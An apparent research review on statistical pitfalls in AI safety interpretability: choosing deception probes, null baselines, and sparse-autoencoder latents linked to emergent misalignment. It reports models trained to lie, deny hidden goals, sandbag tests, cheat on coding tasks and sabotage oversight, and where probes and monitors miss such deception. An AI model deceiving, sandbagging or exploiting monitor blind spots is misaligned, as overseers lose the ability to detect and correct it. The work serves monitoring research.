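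| Independent useless probes | Best AUC on 150 responses | Best AUC on 1,000 responses | Best AUC on 5,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 57 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

A validation set of 150 responses is large enough to rule out useless probes, but too small to rank good ones reliably. For a probe with a true AUC of 0.8 on each of the three datasets, the standard error of its mean AUC is about 0.037, which is larger than the gap between many competing probes. Comparing probes on the same responses cancels part of this noise, especially if the probes are similar.

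The table was also calculated as if the responses were independent, but several responses to one scenario are not. *PRISM* (2026), a study of AI models that use software tools, describes picking the layer at which a probe best recognised unsafe responses. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 10,000 resamples of the validation data, and in one case 3,491 of them contained only one class. About that many would miss the rarer class if it appeared in just one of the units being resampled. The paper warns against taking the selected layer's score as independent confirmation.

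AUC can also be the wrong score to select on. A monitor processes far more honest text than deceptive text, so it needs a threshold that honest text almost never crosses. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects when an AI agent falsifies something. But with the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The 75 honest responses in Natarajan and colleagues' validation set are too few to choose a probe by how much it catches at a 1% false-alarm rate, because that rate would usually produce one false alarm or none.

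### From 0.689 to 0.721 to 0.797

Natarajan and colleagues tested their probes on ten datasets, which ranged from lies told under pressure to deliberate failure on ability tests. A baseline probe with standard instructions had a mean AUC of 0.689. The single probe they picked using the validation responses reached 0.721. When they picked the best probe for each dataset using that dataset's own labels, the mean rose to 0.797.

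The evaluation excluded the validation responses, so luck in the selection did not inflate the 0.721. The gain of 0.032 is still uncertain, because one of the ten datasets has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses. If those include the 50 used for validation, only four remain for the evaluation. Reversing the order of one honest and one deceptive response would then change the mean over all ten datasets by 0.025.

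The 0.797 is an upper bound, and Natarajan and colleagues call it a ceiling. They used the same labels to choose the best probe for each dataset and to score it, so its AUC includes any luck that helped it get chosen. If the 16 probes aimed at specific kinds of deception had been independent and no better than chance, the best probe on each of the ten datasets would have averaged an AUC of about 0.58, given the published dataset sizes. That is a gain of 0.08 from selection alone. The reported gain over the baseline was 0.108.

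Real probes' results are correlated, which makes the effect smaller. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5, selection alone would add about 0.06 to the AUC, and less on datasets where the probes do well, because AUC varies less near 1. But even if the 0.797 were corrected for luck, someone with no labelled examples of the deception they want to catch could not achieve the corrected figure.

The largest gain came on a set of lies about well-known facts, where the AUC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. The best of 16 useless probes would have reached about 0.57, so the selected probe had almost certainly picked up a real signal. But much of the improvement came from replacing a baseline probe that did worse than guessing, since reversing its scores would have given 0.626.

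To check whether the rankings were luck, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, picked the best of the 16 probes on one half and checked its rank on the other. Over ten random splits per dataset, the winner came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% if all 16 were equally likely to win. The mean rank correlation between the halves was 0.69, though it was 0.99 on one dataset and 0.20 on another. This is strong evidence that the probes differ in performance, and the 45% may understate it because near-identical probes can easily swap places. But ranks don't show how much of the 0.797 would remain on data not used to choose the winners. The winners' mean AUC on the halves not used to choose them is the number to compare with 0.721.

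Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether knowing the kind of deception is enough to pick a good probe. For each of the 16 kinds, they had the model produce responses with and without it. The matching probe beat the baseline in 12 of 16 cases, and 16 coin tosses would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The stronger result is that the matching probe ranked among the top three in eight cases, when chance would give about three. However, the model was deceiving on instruction, much as in the probes' training data. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the ceiling can be reached by choosing probes in advance, but to show this they needed to name the right probe for each of the ten original datasets before seeing any scores.

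They attribute the gap between 0.721 and 0.797 to the variety of deception. Their validation set probably contributed too, because it covered only three of the ten datasets and none of the five from MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure. On one of the three, the baseline had an AUC of 0.984, which left almost no room to tell good probes apart. A single probe chosen on a wider sample might have scored above 0.721.

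In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute used the varied instructions to train probes on a range of other models. The median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

### What should a probe have to beat?

The calculations so far compare probes with guessing, but a probe can beat guessing without detecting anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper's equivalent of the salmon is BERT, an early language model, with its trained weights replaced by random ones.

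The researchers gave this random network 300 film reviews, split the activations at each layer into principal components, and correlated every component with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, as about one in twenty would be by chance. The researchers expect a standard correction for multiple comparisons to remove them, as it would have in the salmon study.

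A probe trained on the random network's activations also beat guessing. A correction won't reliably remove this result, because the activations contain information about the reviews. The random network has learned nothing about film reviews, but it still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors, such as the one for "wonderful", go with praise.

An untrained network therefore serves as a second kind of null. Shuffling the labels shows what chance can produce, while randomising the weights shows what a probe can get from the input without any learning by the model. To apply this test, the researchers trained the same probe on 100 randomised copies of the network and calculated

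p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (100 + 1)

With 1,000 reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random copies. When the probe identified parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of another small model, Pythia-160M. This time the random copies kept the trained word vectors. The vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added something. But a comparison with guessing would also have counted information that was already in the word vectors.

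This formula tests one layer at a time. A researcher who searches many layers and settings should run the same search on every random copy and compare the best real probe with the best probe from each random copy.

An untrained network is a weak baseline for a deception probe, because it can't follow a conversation. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a stronger baseline, a trained model with 1 billion parameters. The paper's main probe predicted from a prompt whether a model with 70 billion parameters would give an unusual kind of response. Its balanced accuracy was 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 on, and from layer 16 on it was higher than in all 200 runs with shuffled labels. But the same kind of probe reached 0.72 on the small model, which never gave such responses. The likely reason is that the prompts that led to these responses were more ambiguous, and any competent model detects that.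 Only the remaining 14 points or so can reflect something particular to the large model, and some of those may come from its reading the prompt more closely.

A baseline can also test the probe instead of the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe finds grammatical information in a model or learns the grammar during its own training. They invented control tasks, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. Nothing in the language predicts these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

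On parts of speech, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate and a small neural network 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%. A search by accuracy would have picked the neural network, although its selectivity, the gap between its two accuracies, was 4.5 points against the linear probe's 26.0. Such a search would also have picked the model's first layer over its second, with 97.2% accuracy against 96.6%, although the second layer had the higher selectivity, 31.4 points against 26.0.

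*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such controls are unlike language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In a control task each word always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. More recent controls target the shortcuts that are plausible in each case. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it answer directly. States from early steps helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising which step a state came from. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same step and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUC on average. The controls had slightly less freedom,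 because they used the regularisation chosen for the real probes.

### Do selected probes work on new kinds of deception?

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played lies and tested it on three other datasets. In two of them, a model had traded on inside information and then either denied it when asked or concealed it in a report. In the third, the model deliberately did badly on tests. The AUCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606.

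The activations contained more information than the probe had used. Yoo and Skapars split them into 100 principal components and searched for the few that would let a probe trained on role-play do best on other kinds of deception. With 8 to 15 components, the AUC rose to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on the tests. They measured these values on data left out of the search, so luck did not inflate them as it did Natarajan and colleagues' 0.797. Yoo and Skapars still call the values an upper bound, because the search needed labelled examples of the new kind of deception. To choose components without such labels, they had a language model judge which ones represented a general contrast. This closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on the reports, but only 25% on the tests.

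In a larger check, Cooney and colleagues chose the layer, the type of classifier and its settings using 3,000 responses from models prompted to lie or to be honest. They then trained 13 models to behave in some hidden way and deny it, for instance by inventing academic citations. A probe of the same general design as Natarajan and colleagues' had a median AUC of 0.91 for prompted lies on the models before this training, and 0.75 on the models trained to lie. A probe trained on answers to the question "did you lie?" fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

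Chance can hardly explain these drops. On 3,000 independent responses, even the best of 1,000 useless probes would score only about 0.53, and the high scores for prompted lies were measured on new questions and prompts. The probes detected prompted lies, but much of what they detected was missing from trained lies. Their thresholds transferred even less well than their rankings. The first probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, although with an AUC of 0.75 it still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not.

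A probe can even score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained seven types of probe and tested them on four kinds of lie. On one kind, in which a model falsely denies knowing how to do something dangerous, the standard linear probe had an AUC of 0.14, which is much too far below 0.5 to be chance. Reversing the scores would give 0.86, but an evaluator would need labelled lies of this kind to know to reverse them.

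The best layer also depends on the kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues compared a layer 20% of the way through the model with one at 66%. For lies about whether the model is human or an AI, the deeper layer had an AUC of 0.84 and the earlier one 0.76. For wrong answers given under pressure from a harmful request, the deeper layer had an AUC of 0.31 and the earlier one 0.64. An evaluator who picks a layer using one kind of lie may therefore pick the wrong layer for another kind.

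*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured how the choice of layer affects probes on medical questions. Probes trained on textbook language lost 0.095 in AUC on other styles of writing when the researchers chose the layer using examples of each style, and 0.160 when they chose it using textbook language alone. The 0.095 figure slightly understates the loss because the researchers chose and scored those layers on the same facts.

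### Fixing the layers in advance, or combining them

Some researchers now choose the layer without using the evaluation data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training set and used the earliest of the best-scoring layers. Luck in that choice can't inflate the evaluation scores, though the layer may still suit only the training data. Moustafa and colleagues took their two depths from earlier studies, which avoids a search but assumes that the earlier results carry over.

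Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, instead of choosing one. For their simpler probes, they trained one classifier per layer and averaged the outputs. They would have dropped any layer whose classifier had barely learned the training data, but this never happened. Their larger probes read all six layers at once. They still had to choose training settings such as the learning rate, so they compared 16 or 32 combinations for each type of probe on 5,000 held-out examples. With that many examples, the best of 32 useless probes would score only about 0.52. They repeated the comparison on two other models, and in seven of eight cases the chosen settings came first or second.

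They also used far more varied training data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They tested their probes on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Their most flexible probe had an AUC above 0.90 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. These results are much better than the earlier median of 0.75, but the two teams selected their test responses differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. The data, the probes and the number of layers all changed, so we can't attribute the improvement to combining layers alone.

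A simple baseline did about as well as the probe on these eight models. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This comparison had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The probe did clearly better in other tests, such as spotting sabotage by AI agents.

The one choice not made on the training data was the wording of the follow-up question that the model is asked before the probes read its activations. The wording changed the AUC by up to 0.33 on the smallest model, but by no more than 0.06 on models of the same family with at least 9 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three wordings and used different ones in their two tests on AI agents, apparently because the less specific questions caused false alarms in one of the tests. With only three wordings to choose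 from, luck can have improved the results only slightly, but someone monitoring a new kind of task would have to choose the wording again.

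## How far does the risk apply to internal features picked from millions?

Picking internal features from a sparse autoencoder carries nearly the same risk of chance matches as a Google Correlate search, because there are millions of candidates and sometimes fewer than 20 models to compare them on. In OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, dozens of unrelated features could have perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones by chance. Most of OpenAI's case therefore depends on steering, which means changing a feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

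### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on narrow bad examples to become malicious in general. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced it in GPT-4o with nine sets of wrong answers, one of insecure code and eight of obviously bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They ranked the latents by their average rise over the nine resulting models, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise.

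Wang and colleagues then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents, adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations at every token. Another language model judged how many answers to the 44 test prompts were malicious. For the 40 latents with the strongest effect, they tried 15 strengths each and used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The final ten were the latents that produced the most misalignment at those strengths.

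Latent #10 had the strongest effect. In ordinary text it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Most of the other nine are active on sarcasm, satire or scathing reviews.

The final ten latents ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by size of rise, so six of them were below 200th place. The ranking was therefore good enough to reduce millions of candidates to 1,000, but anyone who kept only the top match would have picked a latent with less control over the model's behaviour.

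### What is perfect separation worth?

Wang and colleagues also trained models on correct answers in the same nine subjects, and these stayed aligned. Latent #10 separated the two groups perfectly, because its activation had risen more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of models.

Suppose there are nine misaligned and nine aligned models, and we put them in order of how much some latent's activation rose. If the latent has nothing to do with misalignment, the nine misaligned models are equally likely to occupy any nine of the 18 places. The number of ways to choose nine places out of 18 is

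18! / (9! × 9!) = 48,620

and in only one of them do the misaligned models take the top nine. An unrelated latent therefore separates the groups with a probability of 1 in 48,620. Among 2.1 million independent latents, about 43 would do so by chance.

| Independent models (misaligned and aligned) | Probability that an unrelated latent separates them | Expected number among 2.1 million latents |
|---|---|---|
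| 2 and 2 | 1 in 6 | 350,000 |
| 5 and 5 | 1 in 252 | 8,300 |
| 9 and 9 | 1 in 48,620 | 43 |
| 17 and 9 | 1 in 3,124,550 | 0.7 |

The last row adds eight models that Wang and colleagues trained on subtly wrong advice and that also became misaligned. With these included, the expected number of latents in the whole dictionary that separate the models by chance is less than one.

The calculation assumes that every latent could separate the models, but a latent that is never active on the test prompts can't. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on four smaller models and found that only 7% to 27% of the latents changed at all after fine-tuning. At those rates, the 43 chance separators would fall to between 3 and 12.

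A bigger problem is that the models are not independent. All of them started from the same GPT-4o, which also wrote the questions and answers for all eight advice subjects, using the same method. If the advice subjects counted as one observation and code as another, there would be only two misaligned and two aligned models, and one unrelated latent in six would separate them by chance. That is the extreme case, since advice on law differs from advice on car repair. Repeating each training run with other random seeds, as Wang and colleagues did, adds hardly any independent models. The latent's activation on a single prompt was enough to classify the models, which shows that the difference between them is large but doesn't increase the number of independent models.

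The nine misaligned models were also used to select the latent, because the ranking favoured latents that rose in them. The eight models trained on subtly wrong advice were not used in the ranking, so they make a better test. For a latent chosen in advance, the probability that all eight rank above the nine aligned models by chance is 1 in 24,310. Allowing for ten finalists raises it to about 1 in 2,400. This is good evidence against luck, though weaker than it looks, because the subtly wrong advice answers the same questions as the obviously wrong advice.

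Adding more models of this kind would not remove a confounder, because misalignment and training on wrong answers occur together in all of them. A latent that only tracked whether the model had learned to give wrong answers would separate the groups as well as one that made the model malicious.

### Evidence from outside the ranking

Steering can distinguish between these two explanations. When Wang and colleagues added the direction of latent #10 to the original GPT-4o, which had seen none of the bad data, it answered in the style of a comic-book villain. When they subtracted the direction from the misaligned models, misalignment fell. They had chosen the final ten latents by the effect of adding them, so subtracting them from different models was a new test. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that subtraction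 almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but less so in the one trained on bad legal advice.

Picking the best ten of 1,000 steering tests is also a screen, so the measured effects of those ten are probably somewhat too high. This bias matters less here because malicious answers are so rare without steering. The models trained on correct answers typically scored exactly zero, so there is little noise that could make a feature look effective by chance.

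A further experiment suggests why the training activates this latent. Wang and colleagues steered the original model with latent #10 and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each training set. Steering improved its predictions for all the sets of wrong advice and worsened them for almost all the sets of correct advice. Training adjusts a model to predict the training data better, so training on wrong advice directly favours activating the latent.

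Wang and colleagues also looked at models that had played no part in the ranking, including some trained on 6,000-example mixtures of right and wrong answers. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The activation of latent #10 had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues suggest using such latents as an early warning.

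A rise at 5% could also mean that the latent tracks bad training data, whether or not the model ever becomes malicious. Models trained on answers written by people help to test this. Some of those answers were wrong, including faulty maths solutions and code with security flaws, but they caused almost no misalignment in models that still wrote coherently, and they barely activated the latent. Wrong answers alone are therefore not enough to raise its activation, although the human errors may be less blatant than the ones GPT-4o produced on request.

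The same experiment shows that a monitor based on this latent would miss some malicious answers. With slightly different training, the models trained on human data became partly incoherent and did give such answers, but the latent's activation stayed low. Although Wang and colleagues think this is a separate phenomenon, because harmless human data caused it almost as often as harmful data, a developer would still want to know about it.

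In another case the latent was more sensitive than the behavioural test. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tasks scored zero for misalignment, but it deceived users more often and was more likely to remove safety checks. Latent #10 was more active in this model than in one trained on honest solutions. Steering the original GPT-4o with the latent made it sabotage oversight and invent facts more often, but didn't increase deception about tools it couldn't access. Steering with a different latent, active on conversations in which one character lies to another, did increase that kind of deception.

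Wang and colleagues call their study a relatively straightforward case. They already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for and had a set of prompts that brought it out, and a language model could easily recognise it. The models differed only by a short period of training on narrow data, so misalignment was likely to be among the largest internal changes. After longer and more varied training, misalignment might be hard to find among many other changes.

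They partly tested how much the ranking depended on knowing the misbehaviour by ranking the latents again using 100 examples from each training set instead of the test prompts. The toxic persona latent came 58th, and the three strongest sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten finalists dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor who didn't know what to look for could therefore have had the main latents on the list, but would have had no score to guide the testing.

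### Choosing by meaning as well as by rank

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same subject, so that changes caused by the subject would cancel out. For each of three subjects, they took the 200 latents that had risen most and read short descriptions of what each responds to. Most responded to things unrelated to alignment, such as the layout of a prompt or particular words. They kept about 30 per model whose descriptions mentioned topics such as jailbreaks, deception, manipulation or mockery, and steered with those.

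About 20% of these latents caused misalignment. The strongest, in the largest Gemma model, made 62% of answers misaligned, while training on bad data made at most 35% misaligned. An earlier study that selected latents differently also found three of the four successful Llama latents, which is hard to explain by chance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) also reports a persona direction that causes misalignment in Qwen2.5 models.

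Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a latent had risen and how strongly steering with it affected behaviour. A latent's description was a better guide to its effect. As a baseline, they steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200 in each of three models. On average, these latents made 0.06% to 0.20% of the answers misaligned, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents chosen by description. The overall difference was 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 4.7).

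This supports filtering by meaning much more strongly than Google's mortgage forecasts did. It also shows that not every latent makes a model malicious when used for steering. The comparison slightly favours the chosen latents, because Vetter and colleagues tried extra steering strengths on the promising ones, but this can hardly explain a difference of more than tenfold.

Filtering latents by their descriptions can keep latents that have little effect and discard some that matter. Four out of five latents with a suspicious description had no notable effect, so the effect still has to be tested. OpenAI's final ten included one latent for "first person narrative" and another for miscellaneous fiction, which few people would have picked as likely causes of malice. Wang and colleagues found them because they steered with all 1,000 candidates.

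A latent that passes one steering test may still not work for another purpose. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the latents that most strongly caused misalignment in Qwen and in one of the Gemma models failed to remove it across subjects when subtracted. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found a similar asymmetry among the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after bad training. Adding some of them back made misaligned models behave well again, but subtracting many of the same latents from the original model did little to make it malicious. They seem to protect against misalignment, but their absence doesn't seem to cause it. The latent whose activation had fallen most was also the best at restoring good behaviour, bringing misalignment below 1% in every model, so the top-ranked latent is sometimes the right choice.

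### Why a correlation doesn't predict the effect of an intervention

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify*, explain why such rankings can mislead. Suppose that two latents, A and B, are both 1 in half of the prompts and both 0 in the other half. The model's output depends only on B and equals its value. Both latents then correlate perfectly with the output. A line fitted to A's values has a slope of 1, which implies that switching A off would lower the output by 1. In fact, switching B off would have that effect, but switching A off would change nothing.

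A's correlation with the output is real, so neither more prompts of the same kind nor a correction for multiple comparisons would help. In the data, A never changes without B, but an intervention on A changes A alone. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, without strong assumptions about the model, no score computed only from activations and outputs can determine the effect of moving the activations in a direction in which they never varied.

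In a model whose weights are available, the missing information is easy to get. Training a neural network already involves computing a gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the output to a small change in each activation. Multiplying these sensitivities by the changes that an intervention would make, and adding up the results, predicts the effect:

predicted effect = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F

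Here Δ is the change in the activations and ∇F is the gradient of the output. In the example, the gradient is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the prediction is right for both.

Guo and colleagues compared how well gradients and linear probes predict the effect of switching off a latent. They tested GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model on simple tasks such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two-digit numbers. They switched off one latent at a time and recorded whether the log-probability of the correct answer rose or fell. Among cases with any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97%, and a linear probe fitted to the latent's values did so in 17% to 35%.

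The probe did worse than a coin toss, which would be right half of the time, because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong and the probe made many of these. It read only the last token of the prompt, where 39% to 53% of the selected latents in GPT-2 and the Gemma models were never active. The probe therefore predicted that switching them off would do nothing, although many of them affected the answer from earlier positions.

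They also tried probes that averaged over all prompt positions, which almost eliminated this blind spot. In three of the four models, the probes and the gradient still gave opposite directions for the effect of 34% to 54% of latents. For the Llama model the figure was 16%, but it came from only 23 latents. Some of the disagreement is noise from fitting lines to small groups of prompts. In a separate comparison for steering, Guo and colleagues found that the two predictions had opposite signs in 27 (19%) of the 141 cases where both were clearly different from zero. A well-measured correlation may therefore give the right direction more often than the headline figures suggest.

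The probe is much less useful for estimating the size of the effect. For latents selected by a statistical test of importance, the gradient typically predicted only 3% to 5% of the effect the probe implied. When Guo and colleagues steered by small amounts, the actual effects matched the gradient's prediction almost exactly.

One of their examples shows how a ranking can fail. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Switching off the top-ranked of 39 latents changed this only to 35.3%, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They found the example with a rule that required gradient-based selection to do better overall, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

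A test on held-out prompts does that better. Guo and colleagues used different methods to select up to ten latents per task, then switched off each set on prompts they had not used for the selection. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or by the probe's slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. Their advantage over sets chosen by the statistical test of importance was less certain, appearing in 23 of the 28. Selecting by gradient should work best here because a gradient directly estimates the effect being measured, but the consistency of the results shows that the choice of score matters.

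Gradients describe only small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a latent's maximum activation, the effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. They also measured the effect on the probability of one known answer, which is easier to differentiate than a judge's verdict on open-ended text. Wang and colleagues began their steering tests at 0.4 times the typical size of the model's activations, which is not a small change. For an intervention of that size, a gradient can help to choose candidates, but researchers have to test the intervention to learn its effect. OpenAI's researchers have since added attribution, which is closely related to gradients, to their own methods (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*).

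### When is association enough?

A monitor only has to detect misbehaviour, so the latent it reads doesn't have to cause it. Searches for flu symptoms don't cause flu, but they are useful for tracking it. If two latents are always active together, a monitor can use either one.

A monitor needs an association strong enough to rule out chance and stable enough to hold in new cases. How hard this is to establish depends on what the monitor has to flag. Wang and colleagues used latent #10 to recognise prompts that try to jailbreak a model by giving it a new persona. Drawing on 15,000 jailbreak attempts and 15,000 ordinary prompts, they distinguished persona jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96. Chance can't explain that result, and a monitor can use the latent this way without a steering experiment. Flagging whole models is harder, because each model is one data point. The failure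 on human data shows that a developer who wanted to rely on the latent for that would need to test it on models that became misaligned in other ways.

Causal evidence still helps in choosing which latent to monitor, because a latent that only accompanies a behaviour can stop doing so. If a new kind of training activated the latent that drives the behaviour but not the one that usually accompanies it, a monitor reading the second latent would miss the change in behaviour. Monitoring a latent that drives the behaviour is safer, though other latents may drive it too. For example, Wang and colleagues found that steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent did not increase deception about unavailable tools, but steering it with a different latent did.

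Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour through a latent needs causal evidence from the start. A developer who suppressed latent A because of its perfect correlation would leave the misbehaviour untouched and might believe it was gone. The evidence also has to match the planned use. A latent that causes misalignment when added may not remove it when subtracted, and one that works after training on bad code may do less after training on bad legal advice. Developers should test the intervention on the model they plan to change, at the strength they plan to use, and check that the answers remain coherent.

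## Which multiple-comparison correction fits which choice?

An evaluator who will adopt a single metric needs a correction that makes even one false match unlikely. An evaluator who is shortlisting candidates for further tests can accept a few false matches, so a milder correction is enough. The data also limit the choice, because overlapping candidates, trending series and related models each violate the assumptions of some methods.

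### Bonferroni and Holm

In a hypothetical screen, an evaluator correlates 80 metrics with benchmark accuracy across 18 independent models. Each correlation has a p-value, the probability that a single unrelated metric would have a correlation at least as high. At the usual limit of 0.05, a correlation of 0.40 is enough to pass, and four out of 80 unrelated metrics would pass on average. The table gives the five best metrics and the p-value limit that each of four corrections sets for them.

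| Metric | Correlation | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.00003 | 0.00063 | 0.00063 | 0.00063 | 0.00013 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.00038 | 0.00063 | 0.00063 | 0.00125 | 0.00025 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.00211 | 0.00063 | 0.00064 | 0.00188 | 0.00038 |
| D | 0.64 | 0.00211 | 0.00063 | 0.00065 | 0.00250 | 0.00050 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.00902 | 0.00063 | 0.00066 | 0.00313 | 0.00063 |
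| Accepted | | | A, B | A, B | A, B, C, D | A |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, which for 80 tests gives 0.05/80 = 0.000625. This controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, here 80 × 0.000625 = 0.05. That limit holds even when the events depend on one another, so Bonferroni needs no assumption about how the metrics are related.

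Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni and valid in all the same cases. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/80, the next with 0.05/79, then 0.05/78, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The thresholds can loosen because if the first metric is a real match, only 79 metrics are left that could produce a false one. With 80 candidates the gain is negligible, but it grows when a large share of the candidates are real matches.

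Both methods depend on counting every test that was run. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing language models, gives an example that ranks nine models by accuracy on a knowledge test. Readers mostly care about the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but the library corrects for all 36 pairs because it compared all of them. After this correction, three of the eight gaps were no longer significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also treats a leaderboard as a multiple-comparisons problem, and cites earlier work in which uncorrected pairwise tests gave unstable rankings.

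By the same rule, a team that tries 80 metrics on six benchmarks has made 480 comparisons, which raises the required correlation across 18 independent models from 0.70 to about 0.77. In the study by Patel and colleagues, the best single metric's correlations with the individual benchmarks ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, so the highest would narrowly pass. If similarities within model families meant that the 18 models counted as only 15 independent ones, the required correlation would be about 0.82, slightly above that highest result.

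### Controlling the share of false matches

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995) proposed instead limiting the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the candidates declared real. If 20 latents go forward to steering tests and two are false positives, the researcher wastes two tests, which is usually acceptable.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last place i where the p-value is no greater than i × q/N, where N is the number of candidates and q is the chosen FDR. It accepts that candidate and all those before it. The reasoning is that among 80 unrelated metrics, about 80 × 0.00211 = 0.17 would have a p-value as low as metric D's. Four metrics had p-values at least that low, so the estimated share of false ones is 0.17/4, or about 4%.

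Metric C misses its own limit but is accepted because D meets the next limit. If C and D are nearly identical, the evaluator has counted one finding twice.

*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) describes a study in which doctors compared a bone drug with a placebo on 18 outcomes. They reported six p-values below 0.05 as significant, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Two of the six would have remained significant under the Bonferroni correction, and four under Benjamini–Hochberg.

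The Benjamini-Hochberg method is valid for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that it also works under a form of positive dependence, in which a high score for one unrelated candidate never makes high scores for the others less likely. One-sided tests on metrics that all correlate positively roughly meet this condition. SAE latents often don't, because some are active only when others are inactive.

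The Benjamini-Yekutieli method allows for any dependence between the tests by dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. This sum is about 5 for 80 candidates and 15 for 2.1 million. In the worked example, the method is stricter than Bonferroni at the first four ranks and accepts only metric A. It therefore makes sense only when the evaluator expects a long list of real matches.

Even when the FDR is controlled, individual lists are unreliable if the tests are correlated. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the share of false matches can then vary widely around its average. Most screens may return no false matches, while an occasional one returns a long list that is mostly false, like the 90 search terms that matched a single random walk on Google Correlate.

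*ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether AI assistants offer useful help that the user didn't request, illustrates the difference between the two goals. The paper correlated three of its scores and six existing benchmarks with one another across 16 models, which gives 36 pairs. Without correction, 33 correlations were significant. All 33 survived Benjamini–Hochberg, which removes few significant results when most of the relations are real, but only 26 survived Holm.

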